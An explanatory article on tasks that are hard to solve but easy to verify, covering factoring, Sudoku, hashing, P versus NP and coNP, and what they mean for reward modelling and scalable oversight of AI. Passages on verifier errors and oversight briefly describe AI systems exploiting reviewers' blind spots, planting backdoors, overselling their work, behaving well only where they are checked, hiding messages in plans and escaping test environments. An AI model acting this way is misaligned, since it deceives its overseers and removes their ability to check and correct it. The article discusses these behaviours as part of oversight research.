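# Tasks That Are Hard to Solve but Easy to Verify, and Human Oversight of AI

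## What does it mean for a task to be hard to solve but easy to verify?

A task is hard to solve but easy to verify when producing a correct answer takes far more effort than checking a proposed one. This difference in effort is called a verification asymmetry. The answer may be a design, a proof, a program or a plan, and verifying it means deciding whether it meets the task's requirements. The idea comes from computer science, and it now matters for supervising AI because people give AI systems work they could not do themselves and hope they can still judge the results.

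### A worked example

Around 1960, a high-school mathematics contest gave entrants five minutes to factor 8051, that is, to find two smaller whole numbers that multiply to give it. Carl Pomerance, an entrant who later became a prominent number theorist, tells the story in *A Tale of Two Sieves* (1996). The plain method is trial division, which means dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes until one leaves no remainder. The search can stop at 89, the last prime below the square root of 8051, because the smaller factor cannot exceed that square root. The first 22 primes fail, and the 23rd, 83, succeeds, leaving 97 as the other factor. Someone who is given 83 and 97 can check the answer with one multiplication.

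The work of finding factors grows much faster than the work of checking them. To factor a number with *d* digits, trial division may have to try every prime below 10^(*d*/2), so adding two digits makes the range ten times as long. Checking two factors of equal length by schoolbook multiplication takes about (*d*/2)² single-digit multiplications.

| Digits in the number | Primes to try, at worst | Single-digit products to check the answer |
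|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 4 |
| 8 | 1,229 | 16 |
| 12 | 78,498 | 36 |
| 20 | 455,052,511 | 100 |
| 260 | about 3 × 10^127 | 16,900 |

Nobody factors long numbers by trial division, and the young Pomerance suspected that the contest problem had a shortcut. He spent too long looking for it and missed the problem. The shortcut, which Futility Closet's *The Clever Way* (2020) reprints, is to write 8051 as 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). The quadratic sieve, a factoring method that Pomerance later invented, automates a search for pairs of squares of this general sort. It takes far less computation than trial division, but the work still climbs steeply as numbers get longer. *CUDA-MPQS* (2026), a paper on running the method on graphics chips, lists 1,791 core-hours (hours of work by one processor core) for a 140-digit number and 11,664 for a 150-digit one. The ten extra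 digits multiplied the work of solving by six and a half, but raised the work of checking by only about 15 per cent.

Larger numbers need another method, the number field sieve. *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm* (2020) reports that a team used it to factor the 250-digit challenge number RSA-250 with roughly 2,700 core-years of computation. In September 2026 an engineer, Eric Lu, posted a 130-digit number online and claimed that it divides RSA-260, which nobody had factored. According to Peter Hall in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, Lu said almost nothing about the method beyond a remark about pencil and paper, and one of the researchers behind the RSA-250 result expected the job to take about three times as much computation as theirs. One division is enough to check the claim, regardless of how Lu found the number or how hard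 it was to find, and John D. Cook (2026) prints both factors in *New RSA number factored*. Later that month Stephen Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, published the factors of an even longer number, which he had found with the AI model Claude. Readers can confirm these factors without trusting Weis or Claude or knowing what Claude did.

"Hard" in these examples means hard with known methods. Factoring the 100-digit number RSA-100 took a few days on a $500,000 machine in 1991, and Cook, in *Factoring RSA100*, repeated the job in about 23 minutes. Cook estimates that factoring a number of the size now commonly used for encryption would take about ten billion times the effort of RSA-260, assuming nobody finds a better algorithm or builds a large enough quantum computer. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) reported that researchers testing unreleased AI models had found mathematical weaknesses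 in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement does not name the algorithms, so we can't conclude anything definite about factoring from it, but it is a reason not to treat any such problem as permanently hard.

### Easier in what sense?

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research plan for training AI systems on human judgements, assumes that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. The paper allows "easier" to mean less labour, less effort, fewer insights, or lower difficulty in the technical sense of complexity theory. For most purposes it is enough to ask whether verifying a solution takes less time, less skill or less computation than finding one. Factoring is a slightly misleading example because verification takes less of all three, while in other tasks it takes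 less of some but not others.

The AI researcher Jason Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that a team of engineers may need years to write the website of a large social network, while any layperson can quickly see whether it works. Checking the website takes both less time and less skill than writing it. Fact-checking an essay also takes less skill than writing it, but it may take longer, since every sentence can require a different source. A patient person with a good library may be able to check the essay without being able to write it.

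Some tasks are about as hard to verify as to solve. Confirming that a named minister held office in a named year is quick only for someone who already knows the answer or can look it up. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), a study of language models as checkers, found a cluster of tasks where checking an answer requires essentially the same knowledge as giving it.

The amount of computation a task requires is also different from the time it takes. Factoring RSA-250 took 2,700 core-years of computation but was finished in several months because thousands of computers shared the work. More machines would have shortened the wait without changing the amount of computation. A trial of a new diet needs hardly any computation, but more computers can't speed it up because researchers have to wait for the subjects to age.

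These distinctions have practical consequences for anyone who supervises work. A reviewer who understands the material but lacks the hours can hire help or check a sample. More hours do little for a reviewer who does not understand the material. (Machine-learning papers also measure something they call the generation-verification gap, a name that, as *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes, covers several distinct phenomena.)

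### Three groups of tasks

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains informally that checking can take less work than solving because producing something good requires searching a vast space of possibilities, while judging one candidate does not. Anyone who has a verifier can in principle solve the task by proposing candidates and testing each in turn, so the extra work of solving is the work of searching. Whether a clever method can always avoid such a search is, roughly, the P versus NP question. This account fits many tasks well, but not all, and it is useful to sort tasks by who has to do the searching.

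A Sudoku is harder to solve than to check. The solver must complete a partly filled nine-by-nine grid so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. With 51 empty squares, there are more than 10^48 ways to fill them in, though a good solver rules out nearly all of these by logic. The checker only has to look at 27 groups of nine digits and make sure that the original clues are still in place. Crosswords are also easier to check than to solve, as are questions that require an AI model to search hundreds of web pages for one obscure fact. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) counted the searches and other tool calls that models made on questions of this kind. For most of the tasks, verifying an answer took fewer calls than finding it, and the difference grew as the tasks became harder.

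Other tasks require no search, either to solve or to verify, and take about as much work to verify as to solve. Wei's example is adding two 900-digit numbers, where the obvious way to check the total is to add them again. Reading someone else's data-processing code closely enough to be sure it is correct can also take as long as writing it.

Yes-or-no questions also tend to be no easier to check than to answer, as Leike and colleagues concede. Suppose the question is whether 8051 has a prime factor below 80. The correct answer is "no", and confirming it by trial division means repeating 22 failed divisions. Leike and colleagues add that checking becomes easier than answering again if the user also asks for an explanation. Here, the answer could be "No, because 8051 is 83 × 97 and both of those are prime". This takes only a moment to check, since a number has only one set of prime factors.

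Other tasks require the verifier to search but not the producer. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 quickly turns any file into a short string of fixed length. *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* (2026) explains that recovering the file from the string is infeasible, and that small changes to the file give a string with no visible relation to the old one. One such task is to supply a string that is the hash of some black-and-white picture, 12 pixels by 12. The producer draws a picture and hashes it. The verifier, given only the string, knows no better method than to hash the possible pictures one by one, and there are about 2 × 10^43 of them. Arbital's *Informed oversight* uses a similar case to show that even a supervisor more intelligent than the producer may be unable to judge the product.

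The producer can fix this by also handing over the picture, which the verifier hashes and compares with the string. Extra information that makes an answer quick to check is called a certificate. But if the request had been for a string that is *not* the hash of any such picture, the producer would have no comparable certificate to offer. A comment on the Arbital page draws this distinction between claims with a short proof and claims that only a counterexample can settle.

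Verifying can also be harder than solving in more ordinary tasks. Code may be fairly easy to write, but showing that it has no security holes can require a full audit, because a flaw could be anywhere. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives a general reason for this. The solver needs only one correct answer and can choose a convenient one, while the verifier must be able to judge any answer, including borderline ones. For example, it is easy to make a 600-digit product of two primes by multiplying two 300-digit primes, but deciding whether an arbitrary 600-digit number is such a product can, as far as anyone knows, require factoring it.

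Which of these groups a task belongs to depends on the requirement being checked and on what the verifier has available. It is easy to check whether a website's pages load but hard to check whether the site is secure. Wei observes that preparation can create an asymmetry: an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of test cases spares the examiner from reading the code. New mathematics can also create one. In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds found a shortcut for checking the product of two matrices (tables of numbers), a task that *When Does Verification Pay Off?* treats as having no such shortcut. To test whether A × B = C, the checker picks a random column of zeros and ones, multiplies it by B and then by A, separately multiplies the original column by C, and compares the two results. This takes much less work than computing the product again. A wrong C passes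 the test at most half the time, and each further random column at least halves that risk.

### Verifiers and their mistakes

A verifier is whatever checks a solution, whether a person, a test, a score, a proof checker or another AI model. Most verifiers make mistakes. Suppose, for example, that a programmer asks an AI model for a program that finds the prime factors of any whole number up to a million. To check it, the programmer writes ten unit tests, each of which runs the program on one number and compares the output with a stored answer.

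The programmer wants a program that works on every number. The count of tests passed is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for that goal. If the program mishandles squares of primes, returning a single 7 for 49, and none of the ten tests includes such a square, the faulty program can pass them all, which is a false positive. If the program is correct but lists 97 before 83, and the stored answer lists 83 first, it fails that test, which is a false negative.

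To find out how often the tests are wrong, the programmer needs a gold standard, a trusted source of correct answers for checking the verifier. The programmer can get one through a slow, exhaustive check, running each program on every number up to a million, multiplying the factors back together each time and confirming that they are prime. Suppose this check shows that 60 of 100 programs are correct and 40 are faulty, and that the ten quick tests reject 3 of the correct ones and accept 8 of the faulty ones. The false-negative rate is then 5 per cent and the false-positive rate 20 per cent.

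How much those rates matter depends on what share of the submitted programs work. Of the 65 programs that the tests accepted, 8 are faulty, which may be tolerable. But if the same tests were run on 1,000 programs of which only 10 work, at the same rates they would accept about 198 faulty programs and 9 or 10 good ones. A verifier that seems respectable on a more even mix of good and faulty programs can be nearly useless for finding a rare success. For many tasks no exhaustive run exists, so nobody can work out the rates.

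### Training on a reward

Developers also use verifiers to train AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm then makes outputs with high rewards more likely. Sometimes the reward comes from an automatic check, such as the result of a board game, a match with an answer key or a set of unit tests. When no simple program can score the work, developers collect human ratings instead. People cannot rate every output that training requires, so developers use the ratings to train a second model, the reward model, which learns to predict human ratings and scores the remaining outputs. Leike and colleagues stress that the human in this arrangement only has to judge outcomes. If judging is easier than doing the task, that person could train a system to do what no human can. By contrast, training by demonstration requires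 someone who can do the task nearly as well as possible, and the system will seldom do much better than that person.

The result then depends on how well the reward tracks what people want. Leike and colleagues give the example of BLEU, which scores a machine translation by its overlap with human translations. They call such measures poor proxies, which produce degenerate results when a system optimises them directly. The problem is greatest with fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria for success and on which competent judges may disagree. *Oversight*, a textbook chapter on AI safety, contrasts Go, where the rules determine who won, with writing a good summary, where readers differ about what counts as good. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (2025), a survey, finds that in creative writing and healthcare it is easy to set an AI system challenging tasks, but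 verifying the results may involve subjective judgement or require an expert.

As AI systems take on work that even experts struggle to evaluate, human ratings become less reliable, both for training and for deciding whether to use the result. Scalable oversight methods are meant to keep human supervision accurate in that situation. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) counts scalable oversight among the leading candidates for training AI agents to do fuzzy, hard-to-supervise work reliably, but says it faces new difficulties when that work is AI safety research. Many of the methods try to turn a hard check into an easier one. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike imagines a language model that writes an entire code base, with subtle bugs that human reviewers would probably miss. If a second model points to a suspicious line, the reviewer can check that line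 for a bug instead of searching the whole code base.

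## Why would people overseeing AI rely on verification being easier?

Someone has to decide whether an AI system's work is good, even when nobody could have done that work unaided. The argument that people can do this has four steps. First, a person can often judge a result they could not have produced. Second, a training algorithm can use such judgements to produce a system more skilled than the judge. Third, that system can help people judge work they could not judge alone. Fourth, people can repeat the process with each new system, as long as judging work stays easier than doing it.

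### Rewarding results instead of giving demonstrations

The first step is Leike and colleagues' Assumption 2, that outcomes are easier to judge than to produce. They offer it as an intuition and say that the plan built on it may not succeed.

A beginner at chess can train a program to play better than they do by rewarding it for each win. The program plays a great many games, and the beginner only has to recognise checkmate. The training algorithm does the hard part, which is working out which moves in a game deserve credit for the win. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. If the program learned by copying the beginner's moves instead, it would play roughly like a beginner, because a user who trains an AI system with demonstrations has to solve that problem themselves.

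For yes-or-no questions, the assumption that verification is easier depends on the system explaining its answer, which it may be unable to do. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, discusses this problem in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). A system might predict a drug's effects on the body without being able to explain how, and a human trial could miss side effects that are slow to appear. Similarly, if a program relied on an unproved claim that some number is prime, Leike would reject the program even if the claim were true. This protects the overseer from false claims the system can't support, but it also means rejecting some good work.

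### Recursive reward modelling

Some results are too hard for people to judge without help. Leike and colleagues mention machine code, corporate networks and the release of a new gene into an ecosystem, where the effects come late. For such cases they propose recursive reward modelling. People first train a system, A1, on a task whose results they can judge themselves. They choose the task so that A1 can help them judge the results of a harder one, for instance by summarising long material or solving part of the problem. They use the judgements they make with A1's help to train A2 on the harder task. A2 then helps them train A3, and so on.

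One example is a system that writes fantasy novels. Rating its drafts is slow and expensive because somebody has to read each one to the end. AI assistants could help by summarising the plot, checking the grammar and tracing how the characters develop. Most educated people could do these jobs themselves, so they can also tell whether an assistant has done them well.

The scheme depends on Assumption 2 at every level. If checking A3's work were as hard as doing it, A2 would have to be about as capable as A3, and people would already have had to supervise A2 on a task as hard as the one they wanted help with. Leike and colleagues therefore require each assistant's task to be simpler and narrower than the task it helps to judge. They compare the argument to a proof by induction, where the conclusion holds for every number only if each step holds.

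A step can fail in several ways. If no assistant has the job of checking some aspect of the work, the next system may do anything at all with that aspect. Small errors may also build up. If each level kept 95 per cent of the accuracy of the level below and nothing corrected the loss, about 60 per cent would remain after ten levels. Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors grow like this or training can dampen them. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike also worries that a system might be better than its supervisors at identifying which tasks they can check. It could then behave well on those tasks without having to behave well on the rest.

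### Leike's evidence

The 2022 essay defends the assumption with examples from formal problems, sports and games, consumer products, jobs and academic research. For formal problems, it cites P versus NP. Most computer scientists believe that P does not equal NP, which would make a large class of problems harder to solve than to check.

Leike argues that any sport worth watching is easier to judge than to play well, because the audience must be able to see who is ahead and playing well must be hard enough for the best players to stand out. This is true, but spectator sports are a biased sample of human tasks, since they survive partly because spectators can follow them. Consumer products vary more. Comparing two smartphones is far easier than building a better one. But as Leike concedes, buyers of nutritional supplements would need laboratory equipment to find out what is in the bottle, and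 low-quality products flood the market.

The argument about jobs is that companies spend much less effort evaluating employees than the employees spend working, yet the evaluations are still useful. If they were worthless, promotions and firings would be close to random, and companies that skipped evaluations should be outcompeting those that did them. At most, this shows that low-effort evaluation is better than none.

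Leike also lists tasks where the principle is generally false, such as hashing and signatures. Writing your own signature is easier than deciding whether a given signature is yours.

### What 77 per cent agreement means

Of Leike's examples, peer review is the closest to the work he most wants to hand over, which is research on making AI safe. He claims that this research is also easier to evaluate than to do, and he gives numbers for peer review. He estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes at least 1,000 hours to write, while four reviewers spending three hours each need only 12 hours in total. If anything, his reviewing estimate is too high, since reviewers took a little under two hours per manuscript in a *British Medical Journal* trial that *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* includes. Yet NeurIPS committees agree on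 77 per cent of decisions, which Leike calls incredibly high.

*The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) describes the experiment that produced the figure. The organisers picked a tenth of the submissions at random and sent each to two separate committees, without telling either committee. Of the 882 papers in the comparison, one set of committees accepted 206 and the other 195, an average acceptance rate of 22.7 per cent. They disagreed on 203 papers and agreed on 679.

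Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Two committees that each accepted 22.7 per cent of papers at random would both accept a given paper 5.15 per cent of the time (0.227 × 0.227) and both reject it 59.75 per cent of the time (0.773 × 0.773), so they would agree on 64.9 per cent of papers.

| | Both accept | Only one accepts | Both reject | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual committees | 99 | 203 | 580 | 77.0% |
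| Random choices at the same rates (rounded) | 46 | 310 | 527 | 64.9% |

A committee that rejected every paper without reading it would have looked even better. It would have agreed with the first set of committees on 676 papers and with the second on 687, about as often as the real committees agreed with each other. Most of the 77 per cent arises because the conference rejects most papers.

The accepted papers are more informative. The two committees agreed on accepting 99 papers. When one committee accepted a paper, the other did so 49.4 per cent of the time, against 22.7 per cent by chance. Many of the disagreements were also mild. The disagreement rate falls from 23 to 16 per cent if we exclude cases where a committee marked its own decision as borderline. So the reviewers loosely share a standard.

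Leike's other figure, 94 per cent agreement on papers chosen for talks or "spotlights", is weaker still. It seems to come from a hypothetical in which the conference accepted only those papers. One committee would have accepted 29 of the 882 papers and the other 25, with 3 in common. That amounts to 94.6 per cent agreement because both would have rejected nearly everything, and picking the same numbers of papers at random would have given 94.1 per cent. In the actual experiment, more than half of the spotlights that either committee recommended were rejected by the other.

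The essay also compares the 77 per cent favourably with the 70 to 80 per cent agreement among people who rated answers from OpenAI's models. If those people were choosing the better of two answers, they would agree 50 per cent of the time by chance, so 75 per cent agreement would show more shared judgement than the committees showed. A comparable figure for papers comes from *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), which used reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences and found that independent reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61 per cent of the time.

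Disagreement rates look similar in other years. In a smaller NeurIPS experiment in 2014, two committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimates from public review scores that committees at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, would have disagreed on 20 to 25 per cent of papers between 2017 and 2025, with no robust trend. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because the method overstated consistency when Huang tested it, using four reviewers per paper, against the 2021 experiment.

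### Why agreement is not correctness

If every paper has one right decision, one committee was wrong each time two disagreed. The 2021 committees then made at least 203 mistakes in 1,764 decisions, or 11.5 per cent, and possibly more, because two committees can agree and both be wrong. As Cortes and Lawrence point out, committees that accepted papers by their number of references would be perfectly consistent but choose badly. *APRES* (2026) reports that committees of language models can be significantly more consistent than human ones, but models with the same blind spots would also agree with each other.

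There is no gold standard for a paper's overall quality against which to check reviewers' scores, so Cortes and Lawrence used citations seven years later as a rough substitute. Among the papers accepted in 2014, the correlation between review scores and citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero, while among rejected papers it was 0.22. Reviewers seem to have been better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones, although citations measure influence, and a sound paper can have little influence.

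Researchers can test whether reviewers catch particular errors by planting them in papers. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes a study in which a journal gave 607 reviewers medical papers containing nine deliberate major errors, of which they found 2.6 on average. Machine-learning reviewers also miss errors. Some of the disagreements between committees at NeurIPS in 2021 arose because only one had spotted a serious flaw, such as an incorrect proof.

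In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a checker built on the language model GPT-5 to look for mistakes in 2,500 published, peer-reviewed AI papers. It flagged an average of 4.7 objective mistakes per paper, and the researchers confirmed 263 of the 316 flags they examined by hand. Most of the mistakes were minor, but the checker marked between 24 and 36 per cent of papers, depending on the venue, as having at least one that might affect how readers interpret or use the results.

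Peer review therefore gives the argument modest support. A verdict reached after twelve hours of reading is some evidence of what another set of reviewers would decide, but much weaker evidence of whether the paper is right. Leike limits his conclusion to the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS, but the goal of that task is the committee's approval, so the committee cannot be wrong about whether a paper succeeds in the way that it can be wrong about whether a proof is correct.

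### The conditions the argument needs

An overseer needs verification to be easier than solving for the task at hand, under the conditions in which the checking will happen. Leike gives the example of computer code, which is usually easier to check than to write because the checker can run it. If the program might contain a trojan or try to escape from the test environment, the checker has to review it carefully before running it, and Leike acknowledges that rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

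Results in mathematics are more encouraging. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three language models check their own solutions to hard problems step by step, and compared their judgments with human annotations. Each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. A model that approved every step would have scored the same on both measures, so the models were detecting at least some of their errors, but doing better than blind approval is a weak test of verification.

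The verifier also has to measure what people want. A system rewarded for getting papers accepted has an incentive to write papers that please reviewers, and reviewers who find an average of 2.6 out of nine errors could accept many papers that please them but are wrong.

The hardest condition is that the system must not learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes. Ordinary records of human judgement are weak evidence on this point, because reviewers who miss some accidental errors may do far worse against a system that training has rewarded for errors reviewers miss. Leike and colleagues (2018) call the problem "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling". In 2022 Leike gave the example of a malicious AI system that plants a backdoor in another model by controlling only the random numbers used in training. A human reviewer who did not know this was possible would approve the code. Leike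 still expected imperfect measures to be useful for a while before systems over-optimised them.

Researchers disagree about how far current systems already do this. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as a document for Anthropic staff, rates most current language models as pretty well aligned, though with some issues. "Aligned" here means roughly that they behave as their developers intend. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes systems that oversell their work, play down problems and make sloppy results look good, mostly on larger and harder tasks. If that is right, the verifier's errors matter most on the tasks that people are least able to check.

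Leike has kept the principle but relies on it for less. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024) still calls easier evaluation the common theme of scalable oversight. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), written at Anthropic, Leike says he is more optimistic than ever, largely because simple changes to training made models behave much better during 2025. But he says this happened "on easy mode", while people could still read and understand what the models produced. He also reports that his team spent a good part of the year on hard fuzzy tasks but made little progress, and that he did not really know why.

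His plan now relies less on people judging work far beyond their own ability. He wants a system about as good as human experts at safety research, whose work those experts can follow. That system would then work out how to supervise anything smarter. In a reply below the essay, a reader objects that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes. If one model, or a few closely related ones, did most of the research, they would tend to make the same subtle errors of judgement, with no independent group to catch them.

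## What does complexity theory say about solving and checking?

Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how much time or memory a problem requires. Leike's 2022 argument that evaluating work is easier than doing it draws partly on the field's most famous question, whether P equals NP. For overseeing AI, the answer to that question would matter less than a distinction the theory makes precise: confirming that something exists is often much easier than confirming that nothing does.

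### P, NP and certificates

P and NP are sets of yes-or-no problems. A problem is in P if some algorithm answers every case correctly in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Polynomial time is a rough definition of "quick". A search through 2^*n* possibilities doesn't run in polynomial time, because each extra symbol of input doubles the work.

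A problem is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate that is quick to check. More exactly, there must be a polynomial-time verifier V such that, for every input *x*:

the answer for *x* is "yes" if and only if V accepts (*x*, *w*) for some certificate *w*, whose length is at most polynomial in the length of *x*.

So a certificate for "yes" exists exactly when the correct answer is "yes". The definition doesn't specify how to find that certificate, and it doesn't require certificates showing that an answer is "no".

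Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Someone who receives a list of 300 names can check it by looking up 44,850 pairs. Among three billion users there are more than 10^2,200 groups of 300, and Fortnow says that nobody knows a significantly faster method than trying them all. (With the group size fixed at 300, trying them all takes about *n*^300 steps, which technically counts as polynomial time. The formal problem avoids this by letting the group size vary with the input.)

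Every problem in P is also in NP, because the verifier can ignore the certificate and work out the answer. P = NP would mean that the reverse also holds, so that every problem with quickly checkable certificates has a quick algorithm. That algorithm would only answer yes or no, but people could use it to find solutions too. Take a solvable Sudoku with 51 empty squares and an algorithm that says whether a partly filled grid can be completed. Write 1 in the first empty square and run the algorithm, then try 2, and so on until the answer is "yes", then move to the next square. This fills the grid in at most 408 runs, eight for each square, since the ninth digit must be right if the other eight fail. (For the theory to apply, the grids have to be able to grow beyond nine by nine.)

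Fortnow notes that a fast algorithm for any one of tens of thousands of problems, including the friendship problem and route planning, would give a fast algorithm for all of them. Theorists call these problems NP-complete, meaning that they are the hardest problems in NP. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm solves any of them on every input. Factoring is not known to be NP-complete, so a proof of P ≠ NP would not rule out a fast way to factor large numbers.

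### Is the question still open?

P versus NP dates from 1971, as Maier (2026) recounts in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*. The problem was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow published the post.

AI systems have recently settled some closely related questions. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The result concerns the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). The proofs show that no formula-like circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent with a number of operations polynomial in the table's size. In response, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson raised his confidence in P ≠ NP from 95 to 96 per cent.

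A day later OpenAI proved a lower limit on the work needed to multiply matrices, which Aaronson had never expected to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, now feels that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". Fortnow, writing after these results, does not expect to live to see one, from a person or a machine. A proof would have to rule out every efficient algorithm, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights, and Fortnow sees no good way to do that. Maier adds that three known barriers each rule out a whole family of proof techniques. The recent results are a reason to doubt any confident forecast that a proof is decades away. Fortnow and Aaronson both believe that P ≠ NP and disagree only about when a proof will come.

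### Why the answer would not settle oversight

P ≠ NP is a claim about worst cases. If it is true, every fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem fails on some inputs, but those inputs may be rare or may never come up. *Computational Complexity* points out that even if P ≠ NP, programs could work well on the cases people care about, and that P = NP could be true because of an algorithm too slow to use. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, quote a cryptographer who says that if P = NP, almost all encryption would be breakable in theory but not necessarily in practice.

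The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned satisfiability, the problem of whether some assignment of true and false to the variables in a logical expression makes the whole expression true. The hypothesis was that solving this problem takes exponential time in the worst case (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). In October 2026, OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose running time eventually grows more slowly than that. But Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, and no computer could store an input so large. The refutation removes an assumption behind many theoretical results but doesn't make any practical calculation faster.

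The theory also requires a formally stated problem, which means someone has to write down exactly what counts as a "yes" in a form that an algorithm can test. In the discussion of John Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, one participant argues that most real-world problems are outside NP for this reason. A shopper who wants the fridge that best serves their own long-term values cannot easily write those values down as a logical circuit. Strictly, a problem that nobody has formalised is neither inside nor outside NP, but the practical point is right, because P versus NP has no bearing on how hard it is to judge a fridge or a research plan.

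Finally, problems in NP have, by definition, certificates that can be checked quickly. Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that people who spend a long time on P versus NP come to feel that checking is easier than solving because they have been thinking about problems chosen for their easily checked solutions. For an arbitrary piece of AI work, an overseer first has to find out whether it can have a certificate at all.

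Oversight doesn't depend on P ≠ NP either. The difference between ten minutes and ten days matters to an overseer with an afternoon to spare, and that difference can exist within P. For example, Freivalds's random test checks the product of two *n*-by-*n* matrices with roughly *n*² operations. Aaronson reports OpenAI's proof that computing the product takes roughly *n*^2.25 operations and that no method can lower the exponent. Ignoring constant factors, checking therefore takes about a tenth as many operations as computing at *n* = 10,000, and the gap widens as *n* grows.

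### Showing that nothing is there

A filled-in Sudoku grid is a certificate that the puzzle has a solution. There is sometimes a short proof that a puzzle has no solution, for instance if the printed clues put two 5s in the same row, but nobody knows a kind of short proof that works for every unsolvable puzzle. A complete record of a failed search always proves that there is no solution, but its length can grow exponentially with the size of the grid.

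Problems where every "no" has a quickly checkable certificate form the class coNP. "Is this puzzle unsolvable?" is in coNP, because a filled grid shows that the answer is "no". Some problems are in both NP and coNP, such as whether 8051 has a prime factor below 80, since its prime factors settle the matter either way. Most theorists believe that NP and coNP are different, but nobody has proved it. This claim is stronger than P ≠ NP, because an algorithm that answers a question quickly answers "no" as quickly as "yes", so if P equalled NP, coNP would equal them both.

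Claims about computer code follow the same pattern. Suppose a function takes two 64-bit numbers and should return the larger. "This code has a flaw" means that some pair of numbers makes it return the wrong one. That pair is a certificate, because a reviewer can check the claim by running the code on it. "This code has no flaw" means that all 2^128 pairs give the right result. Testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 10^22 years. A programmer can prove this particular function correct in a few lines, because it is simple and has an exact specification. For complicated code there may be no short proof, and if there is one, somebody still has to find it.

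Security is even harder to check, because an attacker can use inputs that the reviewer didn't consider. Herley (2016) argues in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* that observation can show that a system is insecure but can't show that an arbitrary system is secure. A successful break-in proves that the system is insecure, but a year without one is consistent with both a secure system and a flaw that nobody has found.

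This matters for oversight because many of the things people most want to know about an AI system's work are claims that nothing is there: no backdoor in the code, no hidden purpose in the plan. A comment under Wentworth's post uses the example of a plan that might contain a secret message. Even if there is no message, showing someone the plan doesn't make it easy for them to verify that. The commenter suggests that checking whether some actions are the first half of a strategy to take over the world may be harder still, and closer to PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time. The overseer would have to consider every way the system might continue, every response people might make, and so on through many rounds. (In an idealised debate between two AI systems, a polynomial-time judge can reach correct answers to any question in PSPACE,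 provided both sides argue optimally.)

### Wentworth's halting example

Wentworth's post describes a task that is harder to verify than to solve: writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops instead of running forever. Solving the task is trivial, since a program that prints a word and stops will do. But no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it halts.

The proof begins by assuming a checker that always gives the right answer. A programmer could use it to build a program D, which takes the text of any program and runs the checker to find out whether that program halts when given its own text. D then runs forever if the checker answers "yes" and halts if it answers "no". Given its own text, D halts if and only if the checker answers that it doesn't, so the checker is wrong about D.

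Several commenters object that the comparison is lopsided because the writer may choose any one program, while the verifier has to handle all of them. One says that the fair counterpart would be to generate every program that halts, which is also impossible. Another argues formally that verifying a fixed yes-or-no problem can never be harder than solving it if we are free to choose what counts as a proof, because the verifier can ignore the proof and run the solver's method.

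Both objections are correct, and Wentworth's example does not contradict complexity theory. But the second objection is little help to overseers who don't have the solver's method or can't run it, which is usually why they delegated the work. The lopsided comparison is also fairly close to their situation, because the AI system chooses what to submit and the overseer has to be ready to check any submission.

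#### Sending it back

One commenter replies that a verifier doesn't have to give a correct verdict on every candidate. If you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and receive one of 6.0000001 inches, you can ask for a taller pile instead of buying a better ruler. Similarly, if you ask for a program that halts and receive one that halts only if it finds a contradiction in arithmetic, you can ask for another.

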